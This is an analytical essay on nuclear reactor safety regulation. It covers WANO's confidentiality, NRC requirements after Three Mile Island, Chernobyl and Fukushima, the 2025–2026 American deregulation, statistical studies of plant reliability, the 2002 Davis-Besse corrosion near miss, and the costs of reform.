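The evidence that confidentiality produces candour is mixed. Members report more events than they used to. In 2013 Regaldo said there were no longer any "silent" reactors that never reported an event, though Prozesky told EPRI Journal in 2017 that WANO still occasionally found reactors that had reported nothing for a year. The improvement may owe as much to WANO pressing its members to report as to their trust in it. Confidentiality also didn't stop TEPCO staff from trying to avoid criticism, because they were worried about the extra work it would bring rather than about the public reading it.

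The IAEA's practice shows that a company can accept more openness. In 2015 an IAEA team spent two weeks at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, and the company put the full report, IAEA's *Report of the Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) Mission* (2015), on its website. This doesn't prove that WANO's reports would stay as frank if they were published, because outsiders can't compare them with the IAEA's.

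Prozesky's argument about regulators is the weakest part of the case for secrecy. It depends on every country having a regulator that can enforce the minimum, and Japan did not have one before 2011. If a WANO team had criticised TEPCO's handling of the tsunami estimate, its report would have gone to TEPCO, which had already decided to wait. INPO is secretive too, but it reports serious problems to the NRC, which can close a plant, as it did at Peach Bottom.

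WANO could gain a lot by giving national regulators its worst findings in confidence, at least in countries where the regulator is independent enough to use them. It could also tell the public when it had visited a plant and which subjects it had examined, without revealing what employees had said. At Fukushima Daiichi, even this limited disclosure would have shown that the plant's two WANO reviews were no assurance against a flood.

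## What regulators changed, left alone and reversed

WANO and INPO can pressure a plant's owner, but only a government regulator can order the owner to move a generator or shut down a reactor. Regulators imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island and Fukushima. They also rejected changes their own staff had proposed, and the United States is now loosening some of its rules.

### How a finding becomes a requirement

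In the United States, a lesson from an accident usually reaches the NRC's five commissioners as a recommendation from an inquiry or the agency's staff. If they accept it, they can issue an order, which binds the owners it names and can take effect at once. They can also write a rule, which covers future plants as well as existing ones but can take years, because the NRC normally has to publish a draft, consider public comments and publish a final version. If the commissioners don't yet know enough, they can require owners to answer under oath questions such as how high a flood could rise at a plant, and then decide whether to change its licence.

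A backfit is a safety change that the NRC imposes on an existing plant. The agency must normally show that a backfit would make the public substantially safer and that the benefit justifies the cost. It can skip this test if a plant is breaking an existing requirement, or if the change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, the minimum level of safety that the law demands. No formula defines adequate protection, so the commissioners use their judgement. Once a requirement is in force, the owner changes the plant or its procedures and NRC inspectors check the work.

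### The action plan after Three Mile Island

The NRC published an action plan, NUREG-0660, in May 1980, with well over a hundred items for itself and the industry. In November, NUREG-0737 listed the changes plant owners had to make and the deadlines for making them. Many of the requirements addressed a specific failure in the Three Mile Island accident.

| Problem in 1979 | What the NRC required |
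|---|---|
| The valve's indicator lamp showed only the signal to close | An indicator of the valve's actual position |
| The crew did not realise that water in the reactor was boiling | A meter showing how close the water was to boiling, and better ways to detect a loss of cooling |
| Procedures worked only if operators knew which fault they had | Procedures based on symptoms, such as falling pressure, whatever the cause |
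| Operators had little engineering training | A technical adviser with that training on every shift |
| Important readings were hard to find among the alarms | A review of every control room and a display of the most important readings |

These changes could help with more than a stuck-open relief valve, because a crew that can see the water approaching boiling can respond to a leak anywhere in the cooling circuit. The NRC also tightened operator licensing, and later required every plant to train its operators on a simulator that matched its own control room. It stationed at least two inspectors permanently at each site.

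The confused evacuation in 1979 led to a new rule on emergency planning. Walker and Wellock write that each utility had to prepare a plan with state and local authorities for evacuating people within 10 miles of its plant. But the NRC could not force a state to cooperate, which gave governors a way to block a reactor. New York refused to take part in planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and its owner eventually agreed never to run it.

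Some of the new requirements proved unnecessary. In 2003 the NRC stopped requiring devices that slowly removed hydrogen from the containment after a pipe break. Research had shown that hydrogen would build up too slowly in that kind of accident to be an early danger, and far too fast in a meltdown for the devices to keep up. The NRC could therefore drop the requirement safely without relying on the absence of accidents.

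### Limits on new requirements: the backfit rule and the safety goals

Owners soon complained about the number of changes. Operators surveyed in 1981 said that the stream of new orders and reports distracted them from running their plants safely, according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, a history of NRC reform by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026) of the Energy Innovation Reform Project, a group that promotes new energy technology. Also in 1981, the NRC created a committee to screen proposals affecting many plants, and in 1985 it strengthened its backfit rule by adding the cost test. The Union of Concerned Scientists sued, and in 1987 a federal appeals court struck down the rule because it could have let the NRC consider cost when deciding what adequate protection required. The NRC reissued the rule in 1988 and made clear that cost could play no part in that decision.

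In August 1986 the commissioners also published safety goals, their first formal statement of how safe a plant should be. A nuclear accident should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for an average person living within a mile of a plant. It should also add no more than 0.1% to the risk of fatal cancer for people within 10 miles. About 1 American in 2,000 died in an accident each year, so the first goal allowed a risk of about 1 in 2 million a year. The NRC later adopted a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year as a benchmark.

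The cost test multiplies the reduction in accident risk by the harm an accident would cause. Suppose a new flood barrier would cut a plant's core damage frequency by 2 in 100,000 a year, and the average meltdown would do $20 billion of harm, including the value of the lives lost. The barrier is then worth $400,000 a year, or $8 million over 20 years if the analyst ignores interest. The NRC could require a barrier costing $5 million but not one costing $10 million. In 2022 the NRC adopted a value of $5,200 for each person-rem of radiation dose avoided, or $520,000 per person-sievert. At the standard 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, that is about $10 million per death.

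The test sensibly avoids heavy spending on trivial risks, but it relies on the kind of calculation that missed the flood at Fukushima. If floods are ten times as frequent as the analyst believes, the barrier is worth $80 million and the NRC was wrong to reject it at $10 million. NRC staff also use the safety goals to screen out small improvements. They normally drop a proposal that would reduce the average core damage frequency by less than about 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. If the calculated frequency is already below that, no improvement can pass this screen, however cheap it is. As the industry's calculated figures improve, it becomes harder for the NRC to require anything new except on grounds of adequate protection.

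### After Chernobyl: repairs in the East, little change in the West

After the Chernobyl accident, Soviet engineers rebuilt the weakest parts of the RBMK. Before the accident, losing all the water from the core could strengthen the chain reaction by more than four times the amount needed for the power to run away within a fraction of a second. The engineers installed about 80 fixed neutron absorbers in each core and required operators to keep many more control rods inserted. These measures, along with more highly enriched fuel to make up for the absorbed neutrons, reduced the effect to below that amount. They also redesigned the control rods so that they no longer pushed water out of the bottom of the core, cut the time for a full shutdown from 18 seconds to about 12, and added a separate set of rods that drop in within about 2.5 seconds.

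This thoroughly repaired the faults that had destroyed Unit 4, but the RBMKs still had no full containment, which would have been very hard to add to such a large reactor. European governments therefore pressed for their closure. Ukraine shut the last reactor at Chernobyl in December 2000, and Lithuania closed its two RBMKs in 2004 and 2009 as a condition of joining the European Union. Russia was still running seven RBMKs in 2024.

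Western regulators changed much less, because their reactors could not have that kind of surge. But Germany and France fitted filtered vents to their containments in the following years. The vents release steam before pressure can break the containment, and their filters trap most of the radioactive material. Sweden had decided before Chernobyl to install them.

The NRC made no comparable change. Chernobyl led Governor Michael Dukakis of Massachusetts to refuse to help plan evacuations around the Seabrook plant, just across the state border in New Hampshire. In 1988 the NRC responded by allowing utilities to submit plans without a state's help, assuming that officials would do their best in a real emergency. The assumption was reasonable, but officials who have never practised a plan will probably carry it out badly. Seabrook received its full-power licence in 1990.

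### After Fukushima: portable equipment and a rejected filter

The NRC moved quickly after Fukushima. A task force of its senior staff reported in July 2011 that American plants posed no imminent danger, but made 12 recommendations, as the NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) recounts. On 12 March 2012 the commissioners ordered every plant to be able to cool its fuel indefinitely without its permanent AC power supply. They also ordered water-level gauges for the pools that hold used fuel. During the accident, American officials had wrongly believed the Unit 4 pool was dry, partly because nobody could measure its water level.

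The industry's answer to the first order was FLEX, the programme that supplied the portable equipment at Duane Arnold. A plant first relies on its batteries and steam-driven pumps. Staff then connect portable generators, pumps and hoses kept on site, and can call for more equipment from depots in Memphis and Phoenix. The equipment is useful whether a flood, a storm or something unforeseen has cut the power, so FLEX is a good example of a lesson that is neither very narrow nor very broad. The commissioners treated it as necessary for adequate protection, so they did not need to justify its cost. They exempted the gauges from the backfit rule.

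The NRC's commissioners were less willing to accept some other proposals. In 2012 NRC staff recommended filtered vents for American boiling water reactors with containments like those at Fukushima. The staff calculated that the filters would cost more than the benefits that could be measured in dollars, but argued that the calculation was uncertain and that another layer of protection was worth having. In 2013 the commissioners ordered stronger vents without requiring filters, and two years later they decided against a rule on filtering. They also rejected the task force's first recommendation, to create a formal category of requirements for accidents beyond the design basis.

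### The 2019 vote on floods and earthquakes

When it issued the 2012 orders, the NRC also told owners to use modern methods to recalculate the floods and earthquakes their plants might face. At some plants the new flood estimate was higher than the one in the design basis. In 2015 the commissioners approved a staff plan to require owners to account for the new flood estimates in their plans for using FLEX. The staff's draft rule of December 2016 covered both floods and earthquakes, and required drills, training, enough staff and working communications.

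On 24 January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two, along party lines, to remove those provisions. The final rule mainly made the 2012 orders permanent. According to Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule*, the estimated cost fell from $1.7 million per site to $110,000.

The Republican majority based its decision on the backfit rule. *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2019), the official record of the vote, records its reasoning. The majority decided that drills, staffing and the other items were not necessary for adequate protection, because the 2012 orders already provided it. It also found no basis for saying that making these items compulsory would increase safety substantially. On the new hazard estimates, it said that the NRC was already examining plants one by one and could still order changes where necessary. It also argued that the 2015 decision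 was an instruction to staff and could not impose duties on owners.

The two Democrats, Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns, replied that the commission had unanimously approved the hazard requirement at the draft stage and that nobody had objected to it in public comments. Baran wrote to a senator that the rule let owners protect the equipment against "the old, outdated hazards". Burns pointed out that Fukushima happened because an owner and a regulator failed to act on new knowledge about floods.

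The majority had a fair legal point that the NRC shouldn't create binding duties through internal memos, and it was right that the agency still had other powers. Unlike Japan's regulator before 2011, the NRC had asked for the new estimates and was reviewing them. But the dissenters had the better argument about safety. A portable generator is no use if the flood that disables the permanent ones also reaches its storage shed. Burns noted that owners had already done most of the work, so a requirement would have cost little. It would mainly have stopped future managers from letting the protection lapse.

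### Japan and Europe

Japan replaced its regulator with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which began work in September 2012 outside the industry ministry. By law, the new regulator could make existing reactors meet new standards, which its predecessor could not. The standards it issued in July 2013 required every owner to reassess earthquake and tsunami hazards, protect the plant against them and prepare for a long loss of power before restarting a reactor.

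The new regulator has used its powers. In 2020 Kyushu Electric had to shut down a reactor at its Sendai plant because it had missed the deadline for building a backup control centre. In 2024 the regulator rejected an application to restart Tsuruga Unit 2 because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor, the first such refusal. Only 14 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident had restarted by the end of 2024, though local opposition and court cases also caused delays. The United States kept its plants running while owners installed FLEX, but Japan had much stronger reasons to stop because its people no longer trusted the old regulator's approvals.

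The European Union kept its existing regulators but had them check one another. In the "stress tests" of 2011 and 2012, owners calculated how far an earthquake or flood could exceed the design basis before fuel began to melt, and how long they could manage without power or cooling water. National regulators reviewed the answers, then teams from other countries reviewed the regulators' work. The results were public, unlike those of WANO's reviews. The European Commission reported that 54 of 145 reactors did not meet current standards for assessing earthquakes and 62 did not meet those for floods. No country had to close a reactor, and each decided which improvements to require.

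France went furthest in addressing the problem that divided the American commissioners. Its regulator required each plant to have a "hardened core" of equipment built to survive earthquakes and floods well beyond the original design basis. This gives more assurance than portable pumps whose storage meets an older standard, but it takes much longer to put in place. American plants had most of their FLEX equipment by the end of 2016, while France expects work on its hardened cores to continue into the 2030s.

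### The American changes of 2025 and 2026

Complaints that the NRC demanded too much continued long after the 1980s. Longstreth and colleagues describe a 1994 study, paid for by utilities, in which 41% of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution by the NRC for refusing its requests. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the agency's budget by a third. Yet in 1997 Congress's auditors had criticised the NRC for letting safety problems go uncorrected. After two years of work and trials at eight reactors, the agency adopted its present inspection system in 2000. The system concentrates on the problems that matter most for risk, and both the industry and a prominent critic welcomed it.

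Congress passed the ADVANCE Act with support from both parties in 2024, directing the NRC not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. President Trump went further with Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025. He accused the agency of "throttling nuclear power development" and of trying to protect Americans from the most remote risks. He ordered it to revise all its regulations within 18 months, set deadlines for licensing decisions, cut staff outside reactor licensing and make inspections less burdensome.

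By September 2026 the work covered 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents, according to a letter to the NRC's chairman published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). The largest proposal came on 1 July. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page document that combines many separate plans to change licensing and also covers safety oversight and the choice of sites. In September, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) described a broad overhaul, still at the proposal stage, that would apply to both existing and new plants.

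| Change | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Overhaul of licensing, oversight and siting rules | Proposed in July; still a proposal in September |
| End of the rule that radiation doses be "as low as reasonably achievable", in favour of fixed thresholds | Proposed in July |
| Use of government test data in commercial applications | Final in October; due to take effect about a month later |
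| Faster hearings for people who contest a licence | Final on 30 October; due to take effect in early December |
| End of compulsory review of licence renewals by the NRC's outside safety advisers | Issued as a final rule, with comments open until 17 December |
| Fewer inspections | Draft cuts reported in March; inspection programme revised by September |
| End of the rule that new designs must withstand an airliner crash | Dropped in January after public objections |

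The last row shows that public comment can still change the outcome. Nuclear News' *NRC updates* (2026) reported that the agency had planned to let the aircraft rule expire along with several obsolete ones, but dropped the plan for the aircraft rule after receiving "significant and adverse" comments. The change to licence renewal reviews is open to similar objections. Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, an article for investors, counts 85 renewals that would no longer need the advisers' review. It makes sense to free the advisers for unfamiliar designs, but some questions about how very old plants age are also new.

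Under the new hearing schedule, the NRC aims to settle most disputes in about a year and the simplest in six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Hearings will start while NRC staff are still reviewing the application. That saves time, but objectors will have to begin arguing their case before they see the staff's conclusions.

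The October rule on test data is for companies that have built a trial reactor under the Department of Energy or the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), it was the first major change to the reactor regulations that the NRC completed under the order. An applicant can use the department's analyses and test results to show that its reactor's safety features work. The applicant must still show how this evidence meets the NRC's rules and account for any differences from the trial reactor in the design, the site or the site's hazards.

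This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating work. A test showing that a reactor shuts itself down when it loses its coolant is as valid in a commercial application as in a government one. But running a trial reactor for two years without trouble provides almost no evidence about accidents that should happen less than once in 10,000 years. The strength of the evidence also depends on how carefully the Department of Energy reviewed the design. ProPublica reports that the department rewrote its safety rules for these reactors and shared them with the companies before making them public.

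Draft plans in March would have cut the time spent inspecting emergency preparedness at plants that are already running by 56%, according to a CNN report that ProPublica cites. The September letter to the chairman says the NRC has since updated and "rebaselined" its inspection system, and asks for the reasons behind each change.

### The case for loosening the rules and the case against

Supporters of the changes point out that no American power reactor has melted down since 1979 and that nuclear plants emit very little pollution. A rule that stops a safe reactor from being built can therefore lead to deaths if a coal or gas plant runs in its place. Some existing rules also fit new designs badly. ProPublica cites fence-height requirements for reactors that companies plan to bury, and staffing rules that assume one crew for each large reactor. Commissioner Willard Libby of the Atomic Energy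 Commission worried as early as 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

The United States has completed only three new reactors in the past 25 years, but regulation is only part of the reason. Cheap gas and the difficulty of financing such expensive projects also discouraged utilities. Slow licensing was already a problem before Three Mile Island. Longstreth and colleagues report that the average time to get a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. They favour a faster NRC, but warn that too much change at once could slow the agency down and damage public trust in nuclear power. They recommend narrow improvements, such as lower fees for applicants and enough staff in the important offices.

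Opponents worry most about the NRC's independence. In June 2025 President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, the first NRC commissioner a president had ever dismissed. ProPublica reports that Seth Cohen, a lawyer who joined the government through Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, told colleagues to assume that the NRC would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do". Cohen is now the Department of Energy's chief counsel for nuclear policy and sits on the committee overseeing the rewrite of the NRC's rules. The White House says that the president appoints all commissioners and can fire them.

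The NRC is still a separate agency, whereas Japan's old regulator was part of a ministry that promoted nuclear power, and there is no evidence so far that the NRC has approved an unsafe reactor. But commissioners who could lose their jobs for rejecting an application are less free to turn down weak ones, and the public has less reason to trust their approvals, even of strong ones. Scott Morris, a former senior NRC official who voted for Trump and supports deregulation, has criticised the political interference for similar reasons.

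The agency is also losing people who remember why its rules exist. ProPublica counted 443 people leaving and 57 joining between January 2025 and February 2026. Losses were especially heavy among staff with ten or more years of experience, who worked on the response to Fukushima. An engineer who was 25 at the time of Three Mile Island is now 72. In September 2026, GAO's *Nuclear Power* called on the NRC to improve how it assesses its staffing needs, since the agency expects many more applications.

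The benefits of reform are clearest for new reactors, where a rule may be blocking a useful plant for no good reason. The case for cutting inspections is much harder to make, because existing plants already run about 90% of the time, so fewer inspections would produce little extra electricity.

### Why a good record cannot settle the argument

The 47 years without a meltdown are consistent with either side's view of the changes. Supporters say the record shows that the rules are stricter than they need to be, and opponents say it shows that strict rules work.

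American reactors have run for roughly 4,600 reactor-years since Three Mile Island. If the true rate of meltdowns were 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the chance of having none in that time would be about 96%. If the rate were ten times higher, the chance would still be 63%. A record with no meltdowns is therefore only about one and a half times as likely under the lower rate as under the higher one. Even if everyone agreed on the lower rate, they could still disagree about whether it was due to the NRC, INPO, better equipment or the owners' wish to avoid expensive shutdowns.

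The results of the present changes will be just as hard to judge. If the changes raised each reactor's yearly risk of a meltdown from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, there would still be a 91% chance of no meltdown at any of the roughly 95 reactors over the next ten years. The changes would probably look like a success, and officials might cite the good record as a reason to go further.

Signs of trouble short of an accident are more informative, but someone has to look for them. In late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant from the 1977 near miss, so that its owner could check the lid of the reactor vessel for cracks, but they then agreed to let it run until February. When workers inspected the lid, they found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general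 later found that concern for the owner's finances had influenced the delay. The plant had seemed to be performing well, and a few more months without an inspection could have led to a serious accident.

The NRC could learn more by reducing inspections at half the plants first and comparing the two groups. The inspection system it adopted in 2000 also began with a trial at a few plants. With about seven precursors a year nationwide, the agency would probably need at least five years to detect a doubling of precursors at the plants with fewer inspections, even if it found them equally well in both groups. That is much longer than the 18 months the order allowed.

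## Whether plants became safer, and what the reforms cost

Meltdowns are too rare to show whether the reforms worked, so the American industry points to figures it can measure every year. It most often cites the output of its plants, the number of emergency shutdowns and the radiation dose its workers receive.

### What the indicators measure

Output, emergency shutdowns and radiation doses have all improved greatly. On a slide in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015), INPO's former head James Ellis summarized the results as "63/92, 7/0, 1/6th". He did not label the numbers, but they appear to mean that output rose from 63% to 92% of the maximum, that the typical reactor went from seven emergency shutdowns a year to none, and that radiation doses fell to a sixth. Government figures give a somewhat lower output for 1980 but show the same trend.

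| Indicator | 1980 | Recent years | Why it is only an indirect sign of meltdown risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output as a share of the maximum | About 56% | About 92% | A plant can run almost without a break while a hidden fault gets worse |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per reactor per year | About 7 | Fewer than 1 | The number shows how often something goes wrong, but not whether the backup systems would work |
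| Workers' combined radiation dose per reactor | About 790 person-rem | Under 100 person-rem | Doses depend mostly on how staff plan and carry out maintenance |

Emergency shutdowns are the most closely connected to meltdowns because they are the first step in many of the accident sequences that risk analysts model. Each one also strains the equipment and gives the safety systems another chance to fail. But a plant's risk may come mainly from something else. Japan had one of the world's lowest rates of unplanned shutdowns before the Fukushima accident. At the invented plant with two diesel generators, floods caused 14 times as much risk as everything else combined, so making all the other faults 14 times rarer would reduce the total risk by only about 6%.

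The NRC's own ratings are even less useful for identifying the most dangerous plants, because nearly every reactor gets the top rating. Nuclear Engineering International reports that 90 of 95 reactors were in the top category for 2025 and the other five were in the second. One of the 90 was Palisades in Michigan, which had not yet restarted after a long closure.

### Fewer breakdowns after Three Mile Island

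*Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) is the most careful study of the years after Three Mile Island. It followed 47 American reactors from 1976 to 1991, through 5,349 periods of continuous running, and recorded whether each period ended in a planned or an unplanned outage. More than 70% of the unplanned outages began with an emergency shutdown.

Simply counting outages per year can mislead. A reactor that is closed for repairs cannot break down, and one that has just restarted is more likely to break down than one that has been running for weeks. The researchers therefore estimated the risk of an unplanned outage at each moment while a reactor was running:

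h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(a + b·x)

Here t is the time since the reactor started up, and h₀(t) is the pattern of risk that all the reactors share. The term b·x adjusts for the time since refuelling, the length of the previous outage and whether the plant was in its first year. Each reactor has its own value of a in each period, so comparing a reactor's values across periods shows whether it became more reliable. If a falls by 0.69, the risk halves.

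The average risk was 20% lower in 1980–1985 than in 1976–1979, and 49% lower (95% interval 44% to 54%) by 1986–1991. The fall was statistically significant at 27 of the 47 reactors, and no reactor had a significant rise. The average run lengthened from 26 days to 53.

David and colleagues gave two reasons to credit the reforms. First, plants usually improve fastest when new, but these plants improved fastest in their second decade, when the new training and control rooms were coming into use. American utilities had 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 in 1988. Second, the improvement was greatest at the plants with the worst records, which the NRC and INPO were watching most closely. It was significant at 12 of the 15 most outage-prone reactors but only 3 of the 15 least prone.

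The argument from timing is good, but the second argument is weaker. Reactors with few outages had little room to improve in absolute terms, and changes there are harder to detect statistically. Some of them improved just as much in proportion: the risk fell by 58% at Palisades, the worst reactor in the sample, and by 62% at Point Beach 1 in Wisconsin, one of the best. The researchers also dismissed the possibility that the worst plants had been unlucky in the 1970s and then returned to normal, because the best plants did not get worse. But if every plant was improving, the best ones could have lost their good luck and still stayed level.

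By their figures, the risk fell by only 14% at one Peach Bottom reactor and 25% at the other, which is consistent with what INPO found there.

Outages are a limited measure of safety, as Three Mile Island's undamaged Unit 1 shows. Before the 1979 accident, it had the lowest outage risk of all 47 reactors, a quarter of the average, yet it had the same valve problem as the reactor that melted.

### Licensing, markets and INPO

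Other researchers have studied one influence at a time. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) compares American reactors by how long the government took to review their applications for an operating licence. A 1% longer review was associated with about 0.4% fewer reportable safety events once the plant was running, and a 50% longer review with about 15% fewer. The result held up with many statistical controls, but it is still a correlation. Reactors with long reviews may have differed in other ways. For example, their owners may have had more time to fix problems before starting up. But if regulators spent longest on the plants that worried them most, the comparison understates the benefit.

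Around 2001, about half of American reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change over the same years at reactors that were not sold, assuming that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. She found fewer emergency shutdowns and other unplanned power changes, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and lower radiation doses at the reactors that were sold, although they also produced more electricity.

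Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems in the data and method. They found a much smaller effect, which was indistinguishable from zero when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. Both studies are consistent with the sales having done no harm, but the evidence that the sales improved safety is fragile. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) warned that the result may depend on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant. She also thought that owners might skip repairs at plants they were about to close.

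INPO's effect is harder to isolate because every American utility with a reactor had joined by the end of 1980, leaving no non-members for comparison. Camacho describes a 1998 MIT study that used a model instead. In the model, INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, even when safety was the only aim. This shows how INPO could pay for itself, but it is much weaker evidence than a comparison of real plants would be, because the results depend on the model builders' assumptions about how inspections change a plant.

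### Is there learning in the accident record?

Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, tested whether accidents worldwide became rarer as the industry gained experience. There were too few meltdowns for such a test, so they included lesser accidents. In their simplest model, the accident rate after N reactor-years of worldwide experience is

rate = α × e^(−βN)

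If β is zero, the industry has learned nothing, and if it is positive, the rate falls as experience grows.

Two lists of accidents gave different results. The Guardian newspaper's list contained 16 relevant events, and the estimated rate fell only from 0.0012 to 0.0009 per reactor-year, a drop that could easily have been chance (p = 0.78). With so few events, the margin of error allows for anything from a sixfold fall in the rate to a nearly fourfold rise, so this is poor evidence that the industry failed to learn.

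The second list, compiled by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, had nearly 100 accidents and was an early version of the database that Wheatley and colleagues later enlarged. The accident rate on Sovacool's list fell from about 1 in 100 reactor-years in 1963 to 1 in 250 in 2010, a statistically significant decline (p = 0.029). Wheatley and colleagues also found a decline. Rose and Sweeting considered the improvement small, given that the industry's total experience had grown 150-fold in that time.

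Both results depend on who reports accidents. Sovacool's list includes 54 accidents in the United States, where about 15 would be expected at the rate in other countries. It seems more likely that American accidents were easier to find out about than that American reactors were more accident-prone. If reporting also became more complete over time, the real improvement was larger than the list suggests.

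### Other explanations for the improvement

Even a real improvement may have had causes other than the reforms:

- **Early faults disappear.** New plants break down often until their staff find the defects. This explains part of the rise in reliability since 1980, but it does not fit well with the faster improvement that David and colleagues found in older plants.
- **Equipment improved.** Better instruments cause fewer false alarms, and therefore fewer unnecessary shutdowns. Some of them were a result of the reforms, but utilities would have bought others anyway.
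- **Breakdowns cost money.** Owners in competitive markets lose income whenever a plant stops. Most of the sales came too late to explain the gains before 1991, but they may explain some of the later ones.
- **Weak plants closed.** If 10 plants in 100 have five shutdowns a year and the rest have one, closing those 10 reduces the average from 1.4 to 1 without making any plant safer. Comparing each reactor with itself largely avoids this problem. But Browns Ferry 1, the fourth most outage-prone reactor in the 1970s, did not run at all in 1986–1991 and so dropped out of the final comparison.
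- **Reporting and enforcement changed.** The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* says that the NRC imposed far fewer penalties by the late 1990s, after Republicans in Congress threatened its budget. A fall in enforcement actions may therefore mean a gentler regulator instead of a safer plant.

No study separates all of these factors. The timing of the gains in the 1980s suggests that the reforms probably caused a good share of the drop in breakdowns, which should also mean fewer meltdowns that begin with an ordinary fault. How much the total risk fell is much less certain, as the next near miss at Davis-Besse showed.

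### Davis-Besse, 2002

The water in a pressurised water reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the chain reaction. At Davis-Besse, some of this water leaked through cracks in a nozzle that carried a control rod drive through the lid of the reactor vessel. As the water evaporated, the acid became concentrated and dissolved the carbon steel around the nozzle. Workers repairing the cracks in March 2002 noticed that the nozzle had moved, and after clearing away deposits they found a hole about the size of a football. The stainless-steel lining that remained was less than half an inch thick and had started to bulge and crack under about 150 times atmospheric pressure.

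The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had seen the most warning signs. A metal structure above the lid made the lid hard to inspect and clean. Engineers had proposed cutting larger openings in the structure years earlier, but managers kept postponing the work. During refuelling in April 2000, staff photographed rust-coloured acid deposits that had flowed out over the lid. They washed off some of the deposits, ran out of time and restarted the reactor. From 1999, rust and boric acid also clogged the filters of the radiation monitors inside the containment. By late 2001, staff were changing these filters every day or two instead of once a month.

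The NRC's resident inspectors knew about the clogged filters and the acid building up in the containment's air coolers, but nobody connected these with the lid. The agency had access to the plant's report on the April 2000 deposits but did not follow it up. Its public indicators for Davis-Besse were all in the best category. In autumn 2001, FirstEnergy gave the NRC a misleading account of how thoroughly it had inspected the nozzles, and the agency relied on that account when it agreed to let the plant run until February.

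INPO had warned its members about boric acid corrosion in the 1980s, and its teams regularly evaluated Davis-Besse, but they did not find the hole either. Since INPO keeps its reports secret, outsiders cannot tell how close the evaluators came to recognising the problem.

The systems for sharing operating experience had at least delivered the information. In 1987 staff at Turkey Point in Florida found hundreds of pounds of boric acid crystals on a reactor lid, with corrosion underneath. The next year the NRC told every owner of a pressurised water reactor to have a programme for preventing such damage. French engineers found a leaking nozzle at the Bugey plant in 1991, and in early 2001 inspectors found dangerous cracks in nozzles at Oconee in South Carolina. Davis-Besse had its own warning in 1998, when acid ate away steel nuts on a valve. But many engineers believed that acid on a hot reactor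 lid would dry into a harmless powder, so they treated the deposits as a cleaning problem.

The warning from Davis-Besse in 1977 did not reach the people who needed it, but this time they had plenty of warnings and misjudged them. The NRC's lessons-learned task force concluded in 2002 that the damage was preventable. It faulted the NRC itself, the plant's owner and the rest of the industry for not following up on what they knew.

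A later analysis estimated that the lining might have lasted another 2 to 13 months. If it had burst, emergency pumps should have kept the core covered with water. But while the plant was closed, engineers found that debris from such a leak could have blocked the recirculating water and damaged some of those pumps. The NRC put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

FirstEnergy had wanted to avoid shutting down the reactor a few weeks early, but it lost two years of production and spent about $600 million on repairs and replacement electricity. The NRC fined it $5.45 million in 2005. In 2006 the company paid another $28 million to avoid prosecution and accepted that its employees had knowingly misled the agency.

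Davis-Besse showed that the NRC, INPO and the reporting systems were not independent layers of protection. All three relied heavily on information from the plant's staff, and the same mistaken belief about boric acid could undermine all three. This does not mean the reforms were useless, since a fault missed at one plant may be caught at dozens of others.

### What the rules cost

Some of the reforms were cheap. INPO would pay for itself if it prevented one simple emergency shutdown a year for every ten reactors. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade association, plant owners spent more than $4 billion on improvements after Fukushima. That is about $40 million per reactor, or roughly 25 cents per megawatt-hour if spread over 20 years of output.

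The rules after Three Mile Island cost far more because they applied to dozens of plants still under construction. Builders had to redesign systems, tear out finished work and pay interest while they waited for approvals. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that tightening regulation had quadrupled the cost of a plant after adjusting for inflation. Commonwealth Edison, a Chicago utility, paid $146 per kilowatt for reactors finished around 1970 and $1,880 for those finished in the mid-1980s, about 13 times as much, while consumer prices roughly tripled.

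Cohen's figure covers the rules of the early 1970s as well as those after the accident, and it assumes that regulation caused nearly all of the increase beyond inflation. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (2016), found that costs were already rising by about 23% a year, after inflation, for American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident. For the 51 reactors still under construction in 1979, costs rose by only 5–10% with each later year of construction start. Their costs ranged from about $1,800 to $11,000 per kilowatt under the same federal rules, so the quality of management must also have made a great difference.

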